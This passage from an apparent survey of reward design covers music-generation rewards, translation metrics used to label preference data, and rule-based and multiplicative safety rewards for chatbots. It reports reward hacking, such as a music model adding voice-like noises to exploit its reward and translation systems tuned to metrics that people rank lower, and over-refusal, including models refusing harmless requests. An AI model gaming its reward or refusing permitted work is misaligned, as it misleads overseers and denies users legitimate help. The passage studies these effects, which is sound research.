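Expert iteration added 35,000 training steps at much lower learning rates, which might have improved the model even without filtering. The entrants could have tested all this by training four models from one checkpoint for the same number of steps, each on 64 of the same 630 clips, chosen in four ways: at random, by TuneJury, by CLAP and by the blend. The whole project took about 40 hours on one graphics card, so three more short runs would have been feasible.

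In *S2Accompanist*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their model on the 20% of training segments that scored highest for production quality and text match. Their entry won the contest's track for smaller models. The fine-tuning lowered FAD from 0.348 to 0.301 in their own tests, but they didn't compare it with fine-tuning on a random 20%, so here too it is unclear how much the selection helped.

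### When the reward is also the yardstick

TuneJury was used both to help choose the expert clips and to compute the table's reward column, so the rise from +0.03 to +0.52 mainly confirms that the selection worked. The CLAP column has the same problem. FAD-CLAP is less independent than it looks because it uses the same CLAP network that feeds TuneJury, and a flaw in that network could raise all three scores. The entrants also chose some of their generation settings using the same 100 prompts that produced the table.

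In one case, the reward misled the model. TuneJury tends to score music with vocals higher, and a model trained on scores for the full recordings learned to add voice-like noises. FAD-CLAP revealed the problem, because this model's result was 0.515, worse than the 0.337 for a model trained on scores for the instrumental parts alone. A second metric can therefore catch some exploitation even when it shares a network with the reward.

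In the official results, the entry came fifth of 16 on FAD-CLAP, seventh on CLAP and joint twelfth on concept coverage, the one metric that the entrants hadn't trained on or tracked in their own tables. The lower rank on concept coverage could reflect over-optimisation, though the model was also one of the smallest. The entry was built around human preferences, but it placed eighth overall and missed the listening test, so no listeners in the contest rated it.

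The listening test also showed that listeners can rate two systems very differently even when their metric scores are similar. Two finalists had nearly identical CLAP scores (0.306 and 0.311) and concept coverage (0.800 and 0.796), and their FAD-CLAP scores were fairly close (0.514 and 0.557). According to Hsieh and colleagues, 35 listeners gave the first an average of 3.3 out of 5 and the second 2.0.

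## Translation: human ratings choose the metric that labels the training pairs

In the music experiments, developers either took a ready-made quality score or trained a reward model on listeners' choices. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) instead used human ratings to help choose an existing metric. Two professional linguists rated a small set of translations, and the researchers looked for the metric that best matched the ratings. That metric then supplied all the labels for MT-Pref, a dataset of 18,000 pairs for fine-tuning.

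The fine-tuned models scored better on most automatic measures, but no human raters compared their translations. In the field's main annual competition, human judges have ranked metric-optimised systems lower than their metric scores would place them.

### How learned translation metrics work

COMET is a network that predicts the rating a person would give a translation. It takes the source text, the machine's translation and a human reference, turns each into a vector with a pretrained multilingual encoder, and outputs one score. Training minimises the squared difference between that score and a human rating.

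Most of the ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has people judge competing systems. In direct assessment, a rater scores each translation on a continuous scale. In MQM, a more detailed scheme, professional translators mark every error with its type and severity, and a formula adds up the penalties.

*METAMETRICS-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) describes how the main metrics differ. COMET's 2022 version was trained largely on direct assessments. xCOMET was trained on direct assessments and then on MQM data, and it marks the errors it detects as well as giving a score. Google's MetricX is built on a different language model and was trained on the same two kinds of rating plus synthetic examples. Its scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better.

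xCOMET and MetricX also work without a reference, and CometKiwi never uses one. This makes them suitable for labelling new text, for which no human translation exists. It also removes a safeguard, since a reference-free metric can give a high score to fluent text in the wrong language. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, concluded that references still help.

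### Two linguists and 2,000 ratings

Agrawal and colleagues used five systems (Google Translate, GPT-4 and three open models) to translate 200 English texts into German and 200 Chinese texts into English. One linguist per direction read all five translations of each text and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with ties allowed. This took each linguist 10 to 11 hours.

The researchers then tested how well reference-free metrics agreed with these ratings, and included COMET, which uses a reference, for comparison. Kendall correlation is the share of translation pairs that the metric and the linguist order the same way, minus the share they order differently. The other measure is how often the metric's top choice was also the linguist's top choice, or tied for it. The last two rows of the table come from the paper's counts of how often each system ranked first.

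| Metric or rule | Kendall, English–German | Kendall, Chinese–English | Top choice matched, English–German | Top choice matched, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two xCOMET models | 0.270 | 0.336 | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Smaller xCOMET model alone | 0.249 | 0.342 | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| MetricX-23-XL | 0.206 | 0.342 | 39.4% | 45.5% |
| COMET, with a reference | 0.234 | 0.169 | 50.5% | 47.1% |
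| Random choice | 0 | 0 | about 26% | about 39% |
| Always Google Translate | – | – | about 31% | about 57% |

The xCOMET average agreed best with the linguists overall, though not in every column. If there were no ties, its correlations would mean that it ordered about 64% of the German pairs and 67% of the English pairs as the linguist did. Its top choices matched the linguist's more often than chance by about 20 percentage points for German but only about 10 for English, because the Chinese–English linguist gave many tied top scores. For Chinese–English, always choosing Google Translate would have matched the linguist more often than any metric did.

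Correlations are low partly because the translations being compared are all good. The five systems' average ratings for German ranged only from 83 to 88, with no significant differences. Metrics do much better when errors are obvious. *VakyArth* (2026), a test of translation involving Indian languages, found a rank correlation of 0.86 between COMET and human scores. Agreement was weakest where a fluent translation missed an implied meaning or mistook who or what a phrase referred to.

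Inconsistency in the linguists' ratings also limits the correlations, but it can't be measured with only one linguist per direction. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) cites Kendall correlations of 0.2 to 0.45 between annotators on high-quality WMT data. Given that range, correlations of 0.27 and 0.34 may be close to the highest that one person's ratings allow, or a better metric could still score considerably higher. The same uncertainty applies to MusicRL's preference model.

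### Training on the metric's choices

To build the training data, up to six systems translated about 1,000 texts in each of 18 language directions. The xCOMET average scored every translation, and each text's highest- and lowest-scoring translations became the preferred and rejected outputs. One older system, NLLB, produced about 46% of the rejected translations. Many of these pairs were therefore probably easier to order than the pairs the linguists rated, so the metric's labels may be more accurate than the correlations suggest. The policy could also learn less from these easier pairs about fine differences between good translations.

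The team trained TowerInstruct, an open translation model, with DPO and with a variant called contrastive preference optimisation, or CPO. CPO drops the starting model from the formula, which saves memory, and adds a term that rewards the policy for making the preferred translation likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

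The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, matters because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two translations' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred translation from −20 to −25 and that of the rejected one from −22 to −40. The gap widens from 2 to 15, so the loss falls, even though the preferred translation is now about 150 times less likely. Agrawal and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in their plain DPO run.

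The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model translating out of English. chrF, an overlap score like BLEU, counts matching runs of characters. The last column is the share of the linguists' 400 texts where the model gave their favourite translation a higher probability than their least favourite.

| Training | chrF | COMET | xCOMET | Agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 85.32 | 53.25% |
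| Imitating the preferred translations | 53.29 | 84.26 | 85.11 | 58.50% |
| DPO | 49.90 | 84.64 | 86.14 | 59.50% |
| DPO after imitation | 53.27 | 84.85 | 85.63 | 59.25% |
| CPO | 52.95 | 85.05 | 86.43 | 59.50% |

CPO brought the model close to the untrained 13-billion-parameter version, which had a COMET score of 85.17 and also agreed with the linguists 59.5% of the time. The rise in agreement from 53.25% to 59.5% amounts to 25 of the 400 texts. Imitation alone, which does not use the rejected translations, accounts for 21 of them. The remaining four are far too few to credit to preference training. Agreement also measures only how well a model tells good translations from bad ones. Plain DPO matched CPO on agreement, but the translations it produced had the lowest chrF.

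The evidence that CPO improved the translations comes mainly from metrics related to the one used to label the training pairs. xCOMET scores determined the pairs, and COMET belongs to the same family. MetricX, which also improved, was trained on the same kinds of ratings. chrF, the most independent measure, rose by 0.7 points under CPO, which is some reassurance, but it rose by 1.0 under imitation. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that only a human evaluation could show whether people prefer the new translations.

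### How much the linguists' ratings added

One of the paper's comparisons comes close to an ablation of the human input. The team relabelled the same texts with an average of xCOMET and CometKiwi, which had agreed less with the linguists than the chosen metric had (Kendall correlations of 0.22 and 0.30). CPO on those labels gave COMET scores of 84.86 for translation out of English and 83.15 into English, compared with 85.05 and 83.14 with the chosen metric. chrF differed by less than 0.3 points in either direction. Using human ratings to choose the metric therefore made little measurable difference here, at least between two metrics this similar.

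The selection of candidate translations mattered more. An earlier dataset, ALMA-R, drew on only two systems and a human reference, and GPT-4 supplied 45% of its preferred translations. The preferred translations were longer on average than the rejected ones. When TowerInstruct was trained on this dataset, it also wrote longer translations. Its COMET score rose, but its chrF score for translation out of English fell to 49.87. A model trained on pairs labeled by a metric can thus pick up the traits of whichever system that metric scores highest.

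The study did not train a model on pairs that the linguists ordered themselves. Agrawal and colleagues cite the cost of human labels, and at their linguists' pace, rating six translations of all 18,000 texts would take more than 1,100 hours. A useful test could be much smaller, because gains into English levelled off at about 400 texts per direction. Rating six translations of 400 texts in each of two directions would take about 50 hours. Training one model on those labels and another on the metric's labels for the same texts would show what is lost when the metric replaces the linguists.

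### Fitting the metric to human preferences

Anugraha and colleagues used human judgements to build a better metric instead of choosing an existing one. They searched for the weighted sum of metrics that best matched three years of MQM ratings. Of the nine candidate metrics with access to a reference, six got a weight of zero, while MetricX got 1.0, xCOMET 0.27 and COMET 0.21. On WMT's 2024 data, the mixture averaged 0.725 on the competition's measures of agreement with human ratings, against 0.721 for the newer MetricX-24 alone. This small gain is consistent with the metrics making similar errors.

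Tan and Monz changed the training method. COMET learns to reproduce ratings, which are noisy. Their metric, ReMedy, learns from pairs of translations of the same text in which one got the higher rating. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin $m$, the difference between the two human ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}}-m\big)$$

This effectively makes ReMedy a preference reward model. Because the loss constrains only the differences between scores, the scores rose to an average of 17 until the researchers penalised those outside −3 to 3. With the same base network as COMET, ReMedy ordered 85.8% of system pairs as people did, compared with 82.8% for COMET. On individual translations, the improvement was only from 54.5% to 55.4%.

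Tan and Monz then replaced xCOMET with ReMedy as the labeller in a CPO run on another translation model. BLEU rose from 28.6 to 29.8 on one test set and from 28.0 to 29.4 on another, and COMET rose by 0.3 points on both. Even xCOMET scored the ReMedy-trained model 0.1 points higher than the model trained on xCOMET's labels. If training on xCOMET's labels had merely taught the model to exploit xCOMET, one would expect xCOMET to score that model higher. This is better evidence for human-fitted labels than the MT-Pref comparison, though again no people judged the translations.

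### Metric interference

A metric that helps produce a system's translations is no longer an unbiased measure of their quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. The interference is indirect when a metric selects training data or preference pairs, and direct when a metric picks the final translation from several candidates.

To study direct interference, they had a 7-billion-parameter Tower model write 20 translations of each text. Under minimum Bayes risk decoding, a metric scores each candidate with the others standing in as references, and the system outputs the one with the highest average. These are the results from English into Chinese, where BLEURT is another metric trained on human ratings:

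| How the system chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Best of 20 by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Best of 20 by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Output selected with a metric scores clearly higher on that metric. If two ordinary systems differed by this much on COMET, people would prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. Here, though, BLEURT falls slightly and the overlap scores fall sharply. Overlap scores may underrate good paraphrases, so they can't show how much of the gain is real.

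The distortion also affects related metrics. On individual texts where chrF did not change, selection by COMET raised the COMET score by almost two points on average. Selection by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. The usual precaution of training on one metric and evaluating with another therefore fails when the two share training data and architecture. MT-Pref used such a pair, xCOMET and COMET, for training and evaluation.

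Indirect interference was milder. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, but models trained on selected data still outscored those trained on random data on most metrics, including the overlap scores. They did not test preference training. MT-Pref's results look more like this milder case, since chrF rose under CPO.

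Their remedy, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET's score would have been without interference. It trains a random forest to predict COMET from other metrics, using translations that no metric helped to select, and replaces the inflated COMET scores with the predictions. The researchers tested it on WMT's 2024 data. For each pair of systems, they tested whether one beat the other and measured how closely the p-value from a metric's scores matched the p-value from human ratings. If the human ratings gave 0.05 and the metric's scores gave 0.25, the pair would score 0.8.

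Over all pairs involving a COMET-optimised system, MintAdjust averaged 0.828, the same as unadjusted COMET. When the other system was also strong, MintAdjust reached 0.685, against 0.678 for COMET and 0.652 for MetricX. A version using only reference-based metrics and trained on other systems' translations averaged 0.866 over all pairs, but a simple average of the same metrics reached 0.846. The adjustment helps a little, and it still depends on metrics that may be distorted.

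### When people and metrics rank the same systems

WMT provides the clearest cases of disagreement because it ranks systems with metrics and then has people judge many of them. Pombal and colleagues report that in 2024, a Tower system that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first in every language pair by the metrics but not by human judgment.

The 2025 competition had a similar case. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two language models prompted to act as judges, and warned that some entrants had optimised for these metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in all but one language pair. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), its developers had trained it using GRPO,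 with a larger xCOMET model and a language-model judge as rewards. The human ranks below include the professional reference translation as a competitor, and a range means that the ratings could not separate the systems within it.

| Direction | Rank by metrics | Rank by people | Human score (0–100) | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
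| English to Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The Arabic result shows that a metric can be badly misleading. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that a metric without information about the target language would probably miss. Human judges also scored several other systems below 5, including some that the metrics had ranked low. Metric training was therefore not necessarily the cause of the error, but the rewards did little to correct it.

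Elsewhere the system did well, but less well than its metric rank implied. It was the best entry in ten language pairs among systems limited to public data and 20 billion parameters. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its choice of rewards may explain the gap between the rankings. Confirming this would require human ratings of the same system before the GRPO stage, which would also show whether that stage helped.

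People sometimes confirm gains from metric-based training. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trained a model with a reward meant to resist exploitation of neural metrics, and annotators compared its translations with those of an existing model, LLaMAX3. Excluding ties, the trained model won about 64% of comparisons from Azerbaijani into Portuguese and 84% from English into Kannada. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) used a method closer to MT-Pref's. It checked a translation judge against human ratings of error severity, then used the judge as a GRPO reward. The resulting model beat one trained only to imitate examples, but the evaluators were two other AI models.

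WMT has since reduced its reliance on metrics. In previous years, the automatic ranking helped decide which systems people would evaluate, but Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate every entry.

A metric can still reduce the number of human ratings needed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses a small human-rated sample to correct metric scores from a much larger set. Suppose system A leads system B by four points on the metric across thousands of unrated texts. On the rated sample, A leads by three points on the metric but by only one point in the human ratings. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the metric's two-point excess and estimates A's true lead at two points. The correction works even for a metric that a system was trained on, as long as the rated texts are a random sample. The share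 of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and those in the human ratings, so a correlation of 0.3 saves only about 9%.

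## Safety training: written rules added to a helpfulness reward model

In the translation experiments, people's ratings helped to choose an automatic metric, whereas in OpenAI's safety training, staff wrote rules for how a chatbot should respond to risky requests. A language model checked each answer against those rules, and the training reward added the result of this check to the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness.

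A safety reward has to limit two opposite errors: giving dangerous help and refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). For example, one of OpenAI's test models declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball. Over-refusal is still a common result of safety training, according to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026).

### From a content policy to yes-or-no statements

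*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simplified content policy that defines which requests are unsafe, covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A second document assigns each category of request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for people who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges their emotional state. The third response is to comply, which the model should do for everything else, including borderline requests such as classifying a hateful text.

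The researchers broke these instructions down into 21 propositions, statements about an answer that are either true or false. Examples are "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". They had noticed that language models judge single traits more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. Rules then rank the combinations. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the best answer apologises, declines and adds nothing else, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks last. (Lists of written criteria for general quality, known as rubrics, work in a similar way.)

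A fixed language model, the grader, reads the request and the answer and replies yes or no to each proposition. The probability it assigns to "yes" is called a feature. Five more features are the probabilities that the answer belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves and used them to refine the grader's prompts by hand.

### Fitting the weights

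The total reward for an answer is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the helpfulness reward model's score, $\phi_i$ the features and $w_i$ their weights. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues needed ranked answers. They had a language model write four answers to order for each of about 6,700 prompts, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one containing the disallowed content. The rules supplied the ranking, so nobody had to compare the answers. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises

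$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions. The table uses invented numbers and only four features, weighted +0.5 for an apology, +1 for declining, −1.5 for judgmental language and −4 for disallowed content.

| Answer | Apology | Declines | Judgmental | Disallowed | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total |
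|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −1.0 | +1.39 | +0.39 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.5 | −0.29 | −0.79 |
| Instructions | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 | +2.0 | −3.91 | −1.91 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the three answers in the reverse of the correct order. With all weights at zero, the loss for the short refusal against the instructions would be $1 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 4$. With the weights above, each answer scores more than a point above the next, so the loss is zero for every pair and the weights stop growing.

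Because the loss includes the helpfulness score, fitting determines how strong the rules must be to outweigh that particular reward model, which deals with the problem of mismatched scales. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* adds that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4 and tuned the rules to affect the total no more than necessary, leaving the reward model to guide matters such as writing style.

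Weights set by hand did worse than fitted weights. With hand-set weights from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for a disallowed one, only 2.9% of answers to requests needing a hard refusal had the ideal style. With weights ten times larger, the share was 67.5%, but the model answered only 87.7% of harmless requests. With fitted weights, the share was 76.7%, and the model answered 93.7% of harmless requests.

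### Human safety labels against written rules

The main experiment compared three large models. One was trained only on helpfulness data, which contained no unsafe requests. Another was also trained on human safety data, for which experienced annotators had rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 7. The third was trained with the rules plus the helpfulness reward model. Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which model had produced each one. The last column shows results from Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

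| Training | Safe answers, human judges | Over-refusals, human judges | Safe answers, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 1.9% | 85.7% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 15.3% | 98.8% |
| Rules plus helpfulness reward | 97.3% | 3.0% | 95.2% |

In Mu and colleagues' experiments, training on human safety data raised over-refusal by 13.4 points, while training with the rules raised it by only about one point. But on the real unsafe prompts, the rule-trained model gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the model trained on human safety data.

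Mu and colleagues combine the share of safe answers and the share of harmless requests answered into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1, the model trained on human safety data 91.7, and the model trained for helpfulness alone 95.8. The rules model's lead over the human-data model is clear, but its 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only model could be chance, since the standard error is about one point. F1 also gives equal weight to unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests, so a developer more worried about unsafe answers might well choose the model trained on human data.

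In a first run with human data, the model refused every harmless request in the test set. The annotators had rated too few refusals of harmless requests as bad, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one in the reward model's data. This imbalance caused the over-refusal even though safety examples made up only 1% of that data. The researchers then added badly rated refusals by hand, and the 15.3% over-refusal rate comes from the corrected version. It therefore reflects how this dataset was put together as much as any general weakness of human judgement. A rule penalises every needless refusal the model produces, so it doesn't depend on the mix of examples in a dataset.

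### What the rules and the reward model each added

Mu and colleagues also trained medium-sized models, four of which form a nearly complete four-arm ablation. All four were first trained to imitate the ideal synthetic answers. The figures here follow the main text rather than the appendix, which appears to swap two column headings.

| Reward on safety prompts | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
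|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 89.7% | 90.0% | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness reward model | 89.2% | 95.6% | 92.3 |
| Rules | 94.1% | 91.3% | 92.7 |
| Both | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 |

The rules made answers safer and the helpfulness reward model reduced over-refusal, as one would expect if the two signals measure different qualities. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) similarly found that reward models trained on helpfulness were better at identifying when a model should answer rather than refuse.

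The evidence that the two signals are complementary is modest. Using both scored 1.4 F1 points higher than using the better one alone, with a standard error of about 1.2. The evaluation also favours the rules because it used the same propositions as the reward, although on different prompts and without the fitted weights. No human judges compared these four models.

### Other reward models, smaller graders and less data

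The rules also improved models whose reward model had different faults. Adding them to the reward model that included human safety data raised the share of harmless requests answered from 75.3% to 91.7% but lowered the share of safe answers from 99.3% to 96.2%. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2. One of F1's two components rose by 10.7 points and the other by 1.1, but the paper's text and table differ on which was which.

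The grader's size mattered mainly for over-refusal. On average, the smallest of four graders judged 44% of propositions correctly and the largest 94%. Models trained with each grader were about equally safe, but those trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests, because the fitted total reward misranked fewer answers to those requests. With the smallest grader, it ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless requests, but in only 5% on requests needing a hard refusal. With the largest grader, the figures were 1.5% and 0.3%.

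Fitting the weights took little data because there were only about 20 weights per response type. Around 300 prompts per type, with four synthetic answers each, were enough for a low error rate. The rules also needed little human labelling, at 518 answers. When the human safety data was cut to the same number of answers, the model trained on it had an F1 of 81.5. This comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

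Staff wrote the rules and checked the AI grader, and annotators ranked the answers used to build the helpfulness reward model. But during training, the grader made every safety judgement, and the researchers warn that this could magnify its biases.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

A sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. In August 2025 OpenAI described a different reward, which it had used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, $s$, and for helpfulness, $h$, and multiply:

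$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer that severely violates the content policy has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. Borderline answers get intermediate safety scores. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

Take a request for the exact wiring and current needed to set off fireworks from a distance, which might come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. With invented scores, three possible answers compare as follows:

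| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $h+s$ | $2h+s$ | $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| General guidance and where to find official standards | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

All three rewards depend on the same two scores. The equal-weight sum ranks the general guidance first, but doubling the weight on helpfulness puts the dangerous instructions first. The product gives those instructions zero reward at either weight. If added detail raises $h$ by 0.1, the equal-weight sum rises by 0.1 even for a dangerous answer, but the product rises by only $0.1 \times s$.

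The product gives both the bare refusal and the dangerous instructions a reward of zero, so training would not favor the refusal. Counting indirect helpfulness solves this, because a refusal that includes an explanation and a useful suggestion then earns more than zero.

Multiplication also needs scores that can't go below zero. If a raw preference score of −2 for a safe answer were multiplied by a safety score of 1, the result would be −2, and an unsafe answer would beat it with 0. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, offer a way round this. They compare each answer's score $r$ with that of a reference answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$, and use

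$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The term $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms of two such probabilities ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose answer A would beat its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while answer B would do so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores relative to the references both sum to 4.39, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so A has the higher transformed sum.

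Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on human preferences about helpfulness and another on human preferences about harmlessness. Summing transformed rewards worked better than summing the raw rewards at every strength of the KL penalty, as judged by a model not used in training. Some of the gain may not come from combining the rewards, because the transformation also flattens very high scores, and Wang and colleagues found that this reduced over-optimisation even with a single reward.

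### How safe-completion training performed

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe-completions and one to either comply or refuse. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. According to AI graders, the safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. That scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so it rewards much the same behaviour as the training did.

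The human evaluation is better evidence. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's content policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, versus 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. Reviewers found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, a win rate of 64% excluding ties.

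These results don't show that multiplying rewards works better than adding them, because the two models also differed in the examples they imitated, and the comparison was with refusal training, not rule-based rewards. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at responding safely to unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals, but that also compares whole models rather than just their rewards.

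Two later projects varied the reward. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), a weighted sum worked only when the weight on safety was far larger than the penalty for over-refusal. With similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. *SafeCap* (2026) reports that a text-and-image model refused 63% of prompts on one safety benchmark when trained with a weighted difference between usefulness and risk, and 55% when trained with the project's own reward. Refusals on general questions stayed below 2%.

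Developers can also use a different score for each type of prompt instead of combining the scores. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a moderation score on harmful prompts and a preference reward model on harmless ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than using the preference reward model for every prompt.

### Boundary Guidance: a safety classifier on its own

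In some systems, a second safeguard screens the model's answers. A classifier estimates the probability $t$ that an answer is unsafe, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if $t$ is at least 0.5. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, a paper first released in October 2025, point out that such a filter makes most of its mistakes near the cutoff. Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards answers for being far from it on either side:

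$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

where $u$ is the score from a preference reward model. An answer with $t = 0.55$ gains only 0.05 from the second term, while answers with $t = 0.02$ and $t = 0.98$ both gain 0.48. Rewarding a clearly unsafe answer makes sense only because the filter should catch it.

Ball and Haupt trained each of four models on the reward model's score, on the classifier term and on both. GPT-4.1 then graded the filtered output for helpfulness (1 to 4, higher is better) and harm (0 to 3, lower is better):

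| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.26 / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.66 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 |

On the three larger models, the classifier alone did as well as or better than the reward model alone, and using both brought no clear improvement over the better single signal. One likely reason is that this reward model already penalised harmful answers. By itself, it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's harm score from 0.19 to 0.03. OpenAI's helpfulness reward model was trained without unsafe requests, so the rules could add more.

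Scale may be another reason. The classifier term can't exceed 0.5, and Ball and Haupt did not rescale the reward model's scores, which could easily vary by more than that. Training on "both" may therefore have mostly meant training on the reward model. Doubling the classifier's weight made little difference on the one model where they tried it.

The results also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the classifier-only models, the 14-billion-parameter model still became more helpful and less harmful, but the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models lost 0.24 and 0.20 points of helpfulness. Each figure comes from a single training run.

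The smallest model, trained on the classifier alone, came to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless requests dropped from 3.14 to 1.24. Ball and Haupt think it lacked the capacity to optimise the reward in any other way. The reward allowed this because a refusal is clearly safe and so scores close to the maximum of 0.5, as much as a good answer to a harmless question. With the reward model added, helpfulness on harmless requests was 2.96.

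A weak classifier had a similar effect on a larger model. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter classifier instead of an 8-billion-parameter one, the model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. As with OpenAI's smaller graders, a less accurate safety signal made the model less helpful.

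## HERO: a reward model that grades within a checker's verdict

OpenAI needed a language model to apply its safety rules, but a simple program can check the final answer to a math problem against the known one. This check is so reliable that a reward model may add little. The 2024 Tülu 3 paper, whose open recipe trains on preferences first and verifiable answers afterwards, reports an attempt to reward both at once and advises against it. Meta's HERO, from October 2025, did better with both signals than with either alone. It uses the reward model only to rank answers that received the same verdict from the checker. However, HERO's reward model learned from checked answers, not from human preferences.

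### Two attempts from 2024

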